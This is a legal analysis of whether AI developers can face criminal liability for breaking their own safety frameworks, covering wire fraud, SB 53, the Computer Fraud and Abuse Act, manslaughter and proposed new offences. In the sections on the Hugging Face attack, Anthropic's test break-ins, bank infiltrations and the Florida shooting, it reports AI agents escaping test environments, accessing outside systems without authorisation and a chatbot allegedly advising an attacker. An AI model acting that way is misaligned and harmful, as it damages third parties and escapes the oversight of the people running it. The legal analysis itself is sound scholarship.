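Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had contracts to sell "investment quality" loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. The government sued under a law that imposes civil penalties for mail or wire fraud affecting a bank. It presented evidence that three executives learned from staff and internal quality reports that many loans were bad, and sold them anyway. A jury found for the government, and the judge imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the corporate defendants and $1 million on one of the executives, Rebecca Mairone.

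The appeals court threw out all of it because the government had no evidence that anyone intended to break the contracts when Countrywide made them, even if the executives had knowingly sold bad loans. The court gave the example of a manufacturer that sincerely promises to supply widgets of a certain standard for five years, then has production problems and knowingly ships substandard widgets without saying anything. The manufacturer has deliberately broken its contract but hasn't committed fraud, because it meant the promise when it made it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, every deliberate breach of contract that involved the mail or an electronic message could become a federal crime.

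The Second Circuit distinguished its case from those in which companies had hidden a breach with new lies, such as false compliance certificates or falsified bills. It also left open whether silence can be fraud when a company has a duty to disclose. The decision doesn't bind federal courts in California, but it relied partly on the California Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Tenzer v. Superscope* that a broken promise alone doesn't prove fraud.

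### What the company was trying to get

A lie is wire fraud only if the liar is trying to obtain money or property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a builder's wire fraud conviction. He had helped write the selection criteria for state-funded projects in Buffalo so that they favoured his own company, which won a $750 million project. Prosecutors had argued that he deprived the organisation awarding the work of information it needed to decide how to use its assets. The Court held that such information is not property.

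In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal fraud conviction doesn't require the victim to end up poorer. A painting company had won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, as the contracts required. It instead bought them elsewhere and paid the disadvantaged business a small fee to pass the invoices along. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. It argued that Pennsylvania had received what it paid for, but the Court upheld the convictions because the company had lied to get the state's money.

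After *Kousisis*, the example company couldn't defend a lie to its customers by showing that the model worked well. But prosecutors would still have to prove why it lied. If it published the false report to keep customers paying, its aim was to get their money. If it wanted only to satisfy a watchdog group, the sales might be what the Court calls an "incidental byproduct" of the lie, which isn't enough for wire fraud. The power to regulate isn't property, so a developer that made a sham safety pledge solely to discourage new laws would probably not commit wire fraud.

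The company's best remaining argument would be that the filter wasn't material to its customers. The Supreme Court did not decide how important a lie has to be. Under the traditional test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would consider its subject important in deciding whether to go ahead. The government itself proposed a stricter test, under which the lie must concern the essence of the bargain. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that the painters' lie would meet that test, because their contracts ran to more than a thousand pages and contained many other obligations.

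A customer that buys a model to write software might consider a biological-weapons filter important but not the essence of the purchase. The developer might then be guilty under the traditional test but not under the stricter one. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if the customer were a laboratory that had asked about the filter before signing.

### Three versions of case 1

Suppose the example company publishes its framework in January and launches the model without the filter on April 1. Whether it has committed wire fraud depends largely on when the executives decided to leave the filter out and on what they said afterwards.

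If a company's executives promised in January to install a filter, in order to attract customers, but never meant to install it, the promise was fraudulent from the start. Prosecutors would need evidence of that intent beyond the breach, such as a January email calling the promise a marketing exercise, or proof that the company never assigned an engineer to build the filter. The case would be harder to prove if the company's safety framework reserved the right to amend it, because the executives could claim that they had always intended to decide later whether to install the filter.

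Suppose instead that the executives meant the promise when they made it, but changed their minds on March 1 and said nothing. Under the *Countrywide* rule, a customer that signed in February has a claim for breach of contract but isn't a victim of fraud. A customer that signs on March 15 with the framework attached could be a victim of fraud, because the company is making that customer a new promise that it has already decided to break.

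Prosecutors might also argue that a company repeats its promise every day it keeps the framework on its website. The government made a similar argument against Countrywide, claiming that the lender renewed its assurances with each sale. It lost because the contracts showed that Countrywide had made those assurances when it signed them. A web page written in the present tense has no signing date, so the argument would be stronger against an AI developer, though still uncertain.

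If the executives change their minds on March 1 and then tell customers on April 1 that the filter is running, the timing rule no longer protects them, because their April statement is about a present fact and they know it is false. The same is true in the original version of case 1, where the company publishes a report as though the filter were on. If the executives did this to protect sales and the filter was material, they could be guilty of wire fraud even if they were sincere in January.

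A large developer can't easily stay silent, because SB 53 requires a transparency report at launch. The developer risks a civil penalty if the report doesn't disclose that the filter is missing, and a fraud charge if it falsely claims the filter is running. A prosecutor might also argue that the reporting requirement creates the duty to disclose that *Countrywide* left open. The developer could answer that silence is fraudulent only when it breaches a duty to a particular customer, not a duty to inform the public. No court appears to have decided the point.

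### Lies to the government

Lying to federal officials can be a crime even if the liar gains nothing. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum is five years in prison. Since 2014, the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" in this section requires proof that the defendant knew making the statement was unlawful.

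A false report on the example company's website probably isn't a statement in a federal matter. It could become one if the company submitted it to the voluntary federal review of new models that President Trump set up in June 2026. The company wouldn't have to take part in the review, but it couldn't lie if it did. A developer that sincerely pledges to the White House that it will hire an auditor, and later doesn't, hasn't made a false statement, because it meant the pledge when it made it.

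Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact, but only if the defendant had a legal duty to reveal it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned an official's concealment convictions because no law required him to disclose the information he left out when he asked for ethics advice.

Section 1001 usually does not cover lies to state agencies, but California makes it a felony to knowingly file a false document with a public office. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a state appeals court applied that law to false records that a fishing-boat operator had sent to the wildlife department. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. An executive who knowingly submitted a false summary might therefore commit that felony.

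Obstruction laws cover what a company does once officials start asking questions, or when it expects them to. Corruptly obstructing a pending agency proceeding, including by giving misleading answers or withholding documents, is a federal crime. Falsifying or destroying a record to impede a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun, is a more serious crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. If the example company altered its logs to make it look as though the filter had been running, prosecutors could charge the people who altered them without proving that the launch was illegal.

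### Two California crimes

California's false-advertising law, section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code, makes it a misdemeanor to publish an untrue or misleading statement to sell something, if the seller knew or should have known it was untrue or misleading. A seller can be convicted even if the statement deceived or hurt no one. The maximum sentence is six months in the county jail and a $2,500 fine.

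This law readily covers AI models, because it applies to services and "anything of any nature whatsoever". Whether it covers a safety document depends on why the company published the document. A model report that salespeople send to customers would be covered. A framework that the company publishes only because SB 53 requires it is less obviously an attempt to sell anything.

Under the "should have known" standard, even the company in case 2 could be guilty if it carelessly told trial customers that it was following its framework. But a prosecutor would have to prove the carelessness beyond a reasonable doubt, and the fine could not exceed the $2,500 per violation already available in a civil case. The main reason to bring a criminal charge would be to threaten an individual with jail. That jail term seems too harsh for an honest misreading and too light for the executives in case 1.

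Section 387 of the Penal Code seems to fit case 1 better. A company or manager that learns of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice commits a crime if it knowingly fails to report the danger to the state's workplace-safety regulator and warn affected employees. They normally have 15 days, but must act immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager can go to prison for up to three years, and a company can be fined up to $1 million.

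Several of the definitions would apply to an AI developer. "Product" includes intangible goods and services, so prosecutors wouldn't need to settle whether software is a product. "Manager" includes people with authority over safety or testing. "Actual knowledge" means having information that would convince a reasonable person in the manager's position, so an executive couldn't deny actual knowledge just by saying he found the test results unconvincing.

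Section 387 probably still doesn't apply to a general-purpose model. The danger must fall within the authority of an agency on the statute's list, which includes regulators of workplaces, food and drugs, cars, aircraft, nuclear power and consumer products. None of them has general authority over the risk that a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, though the statute might apply to a dangerous AI system inside a car or a medical device. In case 1, prosecutors would also have to show that foreseeable use of the model created a "substantial probability" of death or serious harm, which is difficult if only one customer in a million would misuse it. The legislature could add an AI regulator to the list, but the statute would still require a warning only to the agency and employees, not to customers or the public.

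### PG&E and the pipeline rules

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility PG&E exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal regulations require pipeline operators to write and follow a programme for finding and dealing with threats to their pipelines. Knowingly and willfully violating those regulations is a federal crime. The deaths led to the investigation, but prosecutors didn't have to prove that the violations had caused them.

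In August 2016, after a trial of more than five weeks, a jury convicted PG&E on five of 11 pipeline charges and one charge of obstruction (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*). The convictions covered failing to gather information about possible threats and deliberately not classifying a line as high risk (ABC News, *California Utility Guilty Of Obstructing Investigators*, 2016). The jury acquitted PG&E on six charges of failing to keep proper records of tests and repairs (Egelko, *PG&E Convicted Of Obstructing Blast Probe, Breaking Safety Laws*, 2016).

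To prove willfulness, prosecutors presented evidence that PG&E knew its records were inaccurate or incomplete and still relied on them. Their evidence also included PG&E's written policy on manufacturing defects, under which the company did not treat many of its oldest pipelines as high risk, although some ran through residential areas. A written policy is good evidence that a company made a choice rather than overlooked a problem. PG&E gave the policy to federal investigators, then sent a letter claiming that it was an unapproved draft produced by mistake. The company had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011, and the letter led to the obstruction conviction.

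PG&E was therefore guilty partly because it *followed* its own policy. The regulations required operators to treat certain pipelines as high risk after gas pressure exceeded the permitted level, and a company couldn't avoid that duty by adopting a weaker policy. Under a law like SB 53, which lets companies choose their own thresholds, PG&E could have defended itself by showing that it had followed its policy.

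PG&E's fine was $3 million, the statutory maximum of $500,000 for each of six counts. Prosecutors had originally sought $562 million, according to KQED. The judge also placed PG&E on probation for five years under an outside monitor and ordered it to set up a compliance and ethics programme (the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*, 2017). PG&E had to spend $3 million advertising its crimes and perform 10,000 hours of community service, 2,000 of them by senior employees. The sentence didn't prevent another disaster. While still on probation, PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter over a later wildfire.

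### TD Bank and the anti-money-laundering rules

American banks must maintain a programme to detect and report money laundering, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Willfully failing to do so is a crime. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate this duty, to file inaccurate reports and to launder money. Its American parent company pleaded guilty to causing the bank to fail in its programme and reporting duties.

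According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), parts of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "appeared adequate on paper". But executives refused to increase the programme's budget, even as profits and risks grew, and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns, which made it hard to claim the failures were accidental.

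TD Bank agreed to pay a $1.43 billion fine, forfeit $452 million and accept a monitor for three years. It pleaded guilty to money laundering as well as to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, so the penalties weren't only for poor compliance. Federal law can also count each day that a programme is inadequate as a separate violation, which SB 53 doesn't expressly do.

### What SB 53 lacks

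| Feature | Pipeline operators | Banks | Large AI developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written programme required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum standards | Federal regulations specify threats to assess and when to test | Federal rules require controls, a compliance officer, training and independent testing | The framework must address ten topics, but the developer chooses its thresholds and safeguards |
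| Routine government inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Willful violation is a crime | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum prison term for an individual | Five years | Five years, or ten in aggravated cases | None |

If California added only the criminal penalty, it would lack the inspectors and examiners that such penalties depend on elsewhere. They help uncover violations and warn companies about them, and a company that ignores a written warning is much easier to convict of acting willfully. SB 53 relies mainly on developers' own reports and on whistleblowers.

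### Whether California should add a criminal penalty

One argument for a criminal penalty is that the company in case 1 could treat its likely $2 million maximum under SB 53 as a cost of doing business, but not an executive's prison sentence. Slabe adds that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can put a company's safety programme under court supervision. His point about condemnation is persuasive, but supervision is a weaker reason because California can already ask a civil court to order changes, as it is doing in its case against OpenAI.

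Slabe proposes that a developer be guilty of an offence if its AI system causes serious harm, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. He opposes convicting a developer that can prove it did everything right, because this would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and discourage useful work. The offence would not punish a broken promise by itself, so it wouldn't cover cases 1 to 3, in which nobody is hurt.

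The best argument against making a knowing breach a crime is that developers write the promises themselves, so the threat of prison would give them a strong reason to remove whatever definite promises remain in their frameworks. A pipeline operator can't respond that way, because the government writes the minimum rules. Criminal courts also tend to resolve unclear wording in the defendant's favour, so a prosecution over a promise like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would probably fail. The penalty would therefore apply mainly to companies that had made clear promises and kept good records of their test results.

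These objections are much weaker against a crime limited to lying. California could close the gap left by wire fraud law and section 17500 by making it an offence to knowingly publish a false statement about whether a promised safeguard is in place, even if the company wasn't trying to sell anything. The executives in case 1 would be guilty, while the company's honest misreading in case 2 and its open breach in case 3 would remain civil matters. Developers would have little extra reason to weaken their promises, because they could avoid prosecution by telling the truth about breaking them. Criminalizing the breach itself would make more sense after the state had set minimum safeguards that a developer couldn't delete.

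## Crimes that depend on the harm caused

Breaking a safety framework can help prove a crime in California after someone has suffered harm, although it is not a crime in itself. A developer could commit manslaughter, or the crime of damaging another company's computers, without lying to anybody. Prosecutors often have to prove recklessness or gross negligence for offences like these. A framework is good evidence of both, because a company that has described a danger and promised a safeguard against it can't easily claim that it never considered the danger. But a broken promise doesn't prove that the missing safeguard caused the harm, and it can't show the intent that some of these offences also require.

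### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Five of its offences might apply to a developer whose agents break into someone else's system.

| Subsection | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum prison term, first offence |
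|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
| 1030(a)(4) | Accessing a computer without authorisation to further a fraud | Knowing access and intent to defraud | Five years |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | Ten years, or more for serious injury or death |
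| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional access and reckless damage | Five years |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access; none for the damage | One year |

Damaging a computer carries a longer prison term only if the harm is serious, for example if it costs the victims at least $5,000 in a year. Damage means impairing data or a system, so copying files may not count.

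When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It had also left the test environment with one link to the outside world, through another company's software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a test like this could meet subsection (a)(5)(B), because running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a network link open could be reckless disregard of a known risk.

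There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI was reckless. It knew about the link, and it ran the test because it thought the models might be good at hacking. Any assurance it gave about constant oversight would also suggest it thought oversight was necessary. OpenAI could answer that it had closed every other connection, and that nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with the safeguards on.

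According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI had published only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it described to investigators. These incidents could show that OpenAI's staff consciously ignored a risk only if the staff knew about them before the July test.

Anthropic would have a better defence to a charge of recklessness. Its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, which the company attributed to a misconfiguration that left the test environments connected to the internet. If its staff believed the environments were offline, they may have been careless, but they didn't consciously disregard a connection they didn't know about.

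### Who intended the access?

The weak point in the Ballard Spahr argument is that recklessness is enough only for the damage, while the unauthorised access to a computer must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff apparently intended the agents to attack the targets in the test, not Hugging Face. Recklessly failing to contain the agents would not by itself count as intentionally accessing Hugging Face's computers.

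Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate security flaws without disrupting anything, and he had tried to limit the copying. But the program spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he was innocent because he hadn't meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that the law at the time required only that he intended the access, not that he intended to cause damage.

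Cohen and colleagues are right that the program did its damage without further direction from Morris, so a developer can't escape liability merely because no one was directing its software at the time. But Morris wrote the program to enter computers he had no permission to use, partly by guessing passwords. The court noted that Congress had changed the required mental state from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to focus on people who clearly meant to enter other people's files. *Morris* therefore supports punishing someone for unintended damage after an intentional break-in, but OpenAI seems not to have intended the break-in.

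Their other example has the same problem. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal judge in Georgia let a civil suit proceed over a remote software update that Porsche had meant to send but that had unintentionally damaged a customer's car.

An employee who told an AI agent to break into a rival's server would have accessed it intentionally, just as Morris did, so the use of an agent doesn't by itself prevent a conviction. Prosecutors would also have a stronger case if managers learned that an agent was inside a stranger's network and let it continue. Without such evidence, prosecutors would need a court to treat the agents as employees with intentions of their own, as Diamantis proposes. On the known facts, a prosecution of OpenAI under subsection (a)(5)(B) would probably fail.

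A victim who sued for damages under the Act would face the same difficulty, because section 1030(g) allows a civil claim only if someone violated the Act. The section also bars claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face did not sue. According to Slabe, it formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar limit. Recklessness about the damage can be enough for its more serious offences, but the defendant must have known that the act was unauthorised.

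### Federal priorities and the investigations so far

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created the voluntary review of new models and directed the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing section 1030 against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". That includes people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully and later use it for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order relies on existing laws and creates no new offences, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

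Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face criminal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The president's order may make prosecution more likely by changing prosecutors' priorities, but it can't remove the requirement that access be intentional.

The FBI was told about the Hugging Face attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), but federal prosecutors do not appear to have announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI as of early December. The FTC's inquiry is civil. In October, CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* described it as the first official American enforcement action concerning rogue agents.

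On November 18, Arizona's Attorney General, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She did not name the banks or the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges. But Arizona might have an easier case than federal prosecutors, because one part of its computer-tampering law covers someone who, without authority, recklessly disrupts a computer service, and it doesn't separately require intentional access.

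### Manslaughter and the Camp Fire

On November 8, 2018, a worn hook broke on a PG&E power line in northern California. The falling line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The fine was about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no individual employee.

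In California, this kind of manslaughter requires criminal negligence, which means conduct so far below what a careful person would do that it shows a disregard for human life. Prosecutors must prove that a reasonable person would have recognised the danger, but not that the defendant did. In the PG&E case, they argued that the company knew the line was nearly a century old but didn't inspect it closely enough to find the wear. PG&E pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether this was criminal negligence.

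Juries have sometimes been more lenient towards manufacturers. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a Pinto fire that killed three people, although a California jury had already awarded punitive damages over the same model's fuel tank. Arizona prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Just Security concludes from these cases that general awareness of a product's risks is unlikely to make an AI developer guilty.

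The Camp Fire is a weaker precedent for misuse of a model by customers than for accidents caused by a company's own agents. PG&E's own power line started the fire, whereas a developer's model usually hurts someone only because a customer misuses it.

A much worse record can support a murder conviction. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), two large dogs killed a woman in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Their keeper, Marjorie Knoller, had been warned repeatedly and knew she wasn't strong enough to control them. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. The California Supreme Court held that second-degree murder requires a defendant to know that the conduct endangers another person's life, but not that death is highly probable. Executives who have seen one alarming test result have had far less warning than Knoller. Their case would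 be much closer to hers if they still left the filter off after a customer poisoned someone.

### Corporate manslaughter in the United Kingdom

Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The conduct of senior management must be a substantial element in the breach. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances.

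Jurors must consider any breach of health and safety law, how serious it was and how great a risk of death it posed. They may also consider whether the organisation's attitudes, policies or accepted practices encouraged the failure. Evidence that managers routinely ignored a safety framework could therefore help to convict a developer. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and a court can order the company to fix the problem and publicise its conviction. Individuals can't be guilty of this offence, but prosecutors can charge them with gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

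### Applying manslaughter to case 4

The victims in case 4 are hurt but survive, so suppose that one of them dies.

In California, prosecutors would have little trouble showing that the company owed the victim a duty, because it put a dangerous model on the market rather than merely failing to rescue someone. In the United Kingdom, the judge would have to decide whether the company owed the victim a duty under the law of negligence. English courts hesitate to impose a duty to protect people from a stranger's deliberate crime, so prosecutors would argue that the company created the danger by supplying the model. They would also generally have to show that the fatal injury happened in the United Kingdom.

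The prosecution's strongest point is how far the company departed from proper conduct, since its executives knew the test results and left out the promised filter to protect sales. In the United Kingdom, the executives' role would satisfy the senior-management test. Their false report wouldn't have caused the death, but it would make it hard for them to argue that they honestly thought the filter was unnecessary. If a trial customer had killed someone in case 2, the staff's sincere misreading of "deploy" would look more like ordinary carelessness, though a jury would still ask why they gave businesses the model without the filter when they knew that was dangerous.

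The prosecution would most likely fail on causation. Evidence that the filter blocks nine in ten similar requests would greatly help a civil claimant, but a juror could easily find reasonable doubt in the one-in-ten chance that the filter would have made no difference. Prosecutors could get stronger evidence by running the customer's actual requests through the filter. If it blocked all the important ones, the defence would have to argue that the customer might have rephrased them or found the recipe elsewhere.

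The customer's own decision to make the toxin is another problem for prosecutors. In *People v. Cervantes* (2001), a gang member shot and wounded a man at a party, and the man's friends killed a member of the shooter's gang in revenge. The California Supreme Court overturned the shooter's murder conviction because the killers had decided for themselves to kill. The example company would argue the same about its customer. Prosecutors could answer that the company had promised the filter to prevent this kind of crime, but a criminal court may require a closer connection between the company's conduct and the harm than a civil court would.

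A court could therefore convict the company in case 4, but a conviction is far from certain, even though this is the worst of the four cases. If the company were convicted in California, an executive who was personally guilty could go to prison for up to four years.

### Helping someone else's crime

Prosecutors in Florida are considering whether a developer can be an accomplice to its user's crime. On April 21, 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured at least five others. According to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect* (2026), Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT advised the accused man on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where he would encounter more people. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels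 a crime can be guilty as a principal, as though they had committed it.

Uthmeier said he would charge a person with murder for giving the same answers, but that person's guilt would depend on what they knew and wanted. To convict an accomplice in Florida, jurors must find that the accomplice consciously intended the crime to happen. Someone who tells a stranger when a campus is busiest, without knowing why the stranger is asking, is therefore not guilty of murder.

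The law doesn't treat ChatGPT as having intentions, so Florida has to look for them among OpenAI's staff. The state has demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats, according to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* shows that it also wants organisational charts and lists of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. Fox Business reported that Uthmeier, announcing the investigation, said he would look at who "should have done more", but failing to do enough is negligence, which doesn't make anyone an accomplice.

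A Mondaq article suggests that OpenAI could be criminally liable if it knew that criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. Those mental states might support a manslaughter charge, but the accomplice theory requires intent. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court similarly held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by providing the group with the same services as everyone else and failing to remove it. The decision doesn't bind Florida's criminal courts, but it reflects the same idea of what counts as helping.

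OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. The company also says it found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the account information to the police. The public availability of ChatGPT's answers is not a complete defence, because someone who deliberately helps a murderer by reading him a bus timetable is still an accomplice. OpenAI's better argument is that nobody at the company wanted the shooting to happen or knew the user was planning it.

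The investigation was still under way in September (CBS News, *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*), and Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI by early December. The civil suits are also unresolved. On November 25, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims of survivors and victims' families (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

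The accomplice theory would probably fail in case 4 too, because the company sold the same unfiltered model to everyone, much as FedEx gave illegal pharmacies its ordinary service. The theory would be much stronger against a salesperson who knew what the customer planned and taught them how to phrase requests for a toxin.

English law goes somewhat further. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting an offence if they do something capable of helping, believing that the offence will be committed and that what they do will help. A developer with millions of users might believe that one of them will commit a crime with its model. It is unclear whether such a general belief would be enough, and the Act has a defence for people who acted reasonably.

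### Slabe's proposed offence

Slabe argues that no existing crime squarely fits the Hugging Face attack, because the agents did things that would be crimes if a person did them, but no person had the necessary guilty mind. He proposes an offence with two elements and a defence.

Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the legislature, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. They wouldn't have to show that the system knew or intended anything, or that its conduct matched an existing crime. Deployment would include internal use, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by calling the incident a test.

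The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe bases this on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in which the company must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. The British offence requires a person to commit fraud, whereas his proposed offence would require only harm.

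In case 4 this would relieve the prosecution of its hardest task, proving that the filter would have stopped the customer. The prosecution would still have to prove that the model had caused or materially contributed to the harm. The company would have to defend its precautions, and its own framework would be very strong evidence against it. But it could be convicted for omitting a filter that would have failed anyway. A fairer version would let the company avoid conviction by proving that proper precautions would have made no difference.

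The harm threshold could undermine the proposal. Slabe acknowledges that the damage from the recent incidents was contained, so if legislators set the threshold at deaths or major economic loss, the offence wouldn't cover the attack that prompted the proposal. A low threshold would cover the attack, but also many minor failures.

### Florida's proposal

On September 8, 2026, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime. According to CBS News, he would target companies with "practical control" over the design, training, deployment or safety settings. They could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in Florida. Legislators are not expected to consider the proposal before their March 2027 session.

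Uthmeier concedes that "you can't lock up a company behind bars", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), and his office is examining how much executives knew about their chatbots' behaviour. He justifies the proposal by arguing that AI is "not a silent tool", because it answers questions and "walks someone through the plan" (MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026)).

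The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not release the proposal's full wording. The public descriptions mention neither a required mental state nor a defence for careful companies. Without either, a developer could be guilty because a burglar used its chatbot to translate a message, unless the law defined "participates" narrowly.

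### Objections to the new offences

Slabe's offence would reverse the usual burden of proof on the main issue, the company's fault. Jurors who thought the precautions were equally likely to be reasonable or unreasonable would have to convict. Slabe replies that the company has the evidence. English courts have accepted that reasoning for workplace safety offences, and in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the U.S. Supreme Court let states require defendants to prove some defences. But the Court also said there were limits, and an offence that requires the defendant to disprove fault entirely might exceed them. The objection is less serious for a company that faces a fine than for an executive who faces prison.

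Companies could also complain that nobody can know in advance what "reasonable precautions" are for a technology that changes every few months. A jury might judge a test from early 2026 by what people learned from the Hugging Face attack in July. The British government reduced this problem for fraud by publishing guidance on prevention procedures, and a legislature could require similar guidance for AI. An external standard would at least avoid a weakness of SB 53, because a developer couldn't make its precautions reasonable by deleting a promise from its framework.

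The threat of prosecution could discourage useful work, especially at small companies that can't afford a long trial even if they expect to win. Slabe opposes criminal liability without fault partly for this reason, and says that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about". That is too optimistic, since a company that took proper precautions would still have to pay to prove it. Still, with the defence, his proposal would deter careful developers much less than Florida's would without one.

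The most troubling objection is that companies might stop looking for their own failures. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins by reviewing old test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything. If each discovery could lead to a prosecution, a company's lawyers might advise against such a review. The due-diligence defence would encourage reviews, because a company that never checks its records would struggle to prove it had been diligent. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to document the risks and containment measures before reducing a model's safeguards.

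Legislators could strengthen that incentive by limiting the use of voluntary reports as evidence. American aviation regulators similarly waive certain penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations, but not for accidents or crimes. A rule for AI developers could protect a developer that reported an escape before anyone was seriously hurt, but still let prosecutors charge one that hid the escape and ran the same test again.

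## What a good motive changes

Prosecutors must prove what a company did and, for most serious crimes, what it knew or intended, but they rarely have to prove why it broke the law. A company that knowingly breaks a rule for a good reason has still knowingly broken it. A good motive matters mostly when officials decide whether to bring a case and when judges decide how much the company should pay.

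### Motive and intent

In May 1968 nine Catholic opponents of the Vietnam War took hundreds of draft records from an office in Catonsville, Maryland, and burned them with homemade napalm. They argued that they had no bad purpose and so hadn't acted willfully. In *United States v. Moylan* (1969), a federal appeals court answered that this confused motive with intent. The protesters meant to destroy the files and knew that it was illegal, which was enough to make their actions willful.

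The company in case 3 is in much the same position, because its wish to help vaccine researchers doesn't make the launch any less deliberate.

Some crimes, such as wire fraud, require a particular purpose. But courts look at the immediate aim, so an executive who lies to customers to get their money is guilty even if she plans to give it all to a hospital.

An employee's motive can also affect whether a company is guilty of the employee's crime, because American federal law requires the employee to have acted at least partly to benefit the company. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* cites a 1985 case in which Automated Medical Laboratories claimed an employee had acted only out of personal ambition. The court upheld the company's conviction because the employee's career depended partly on the company doing well.

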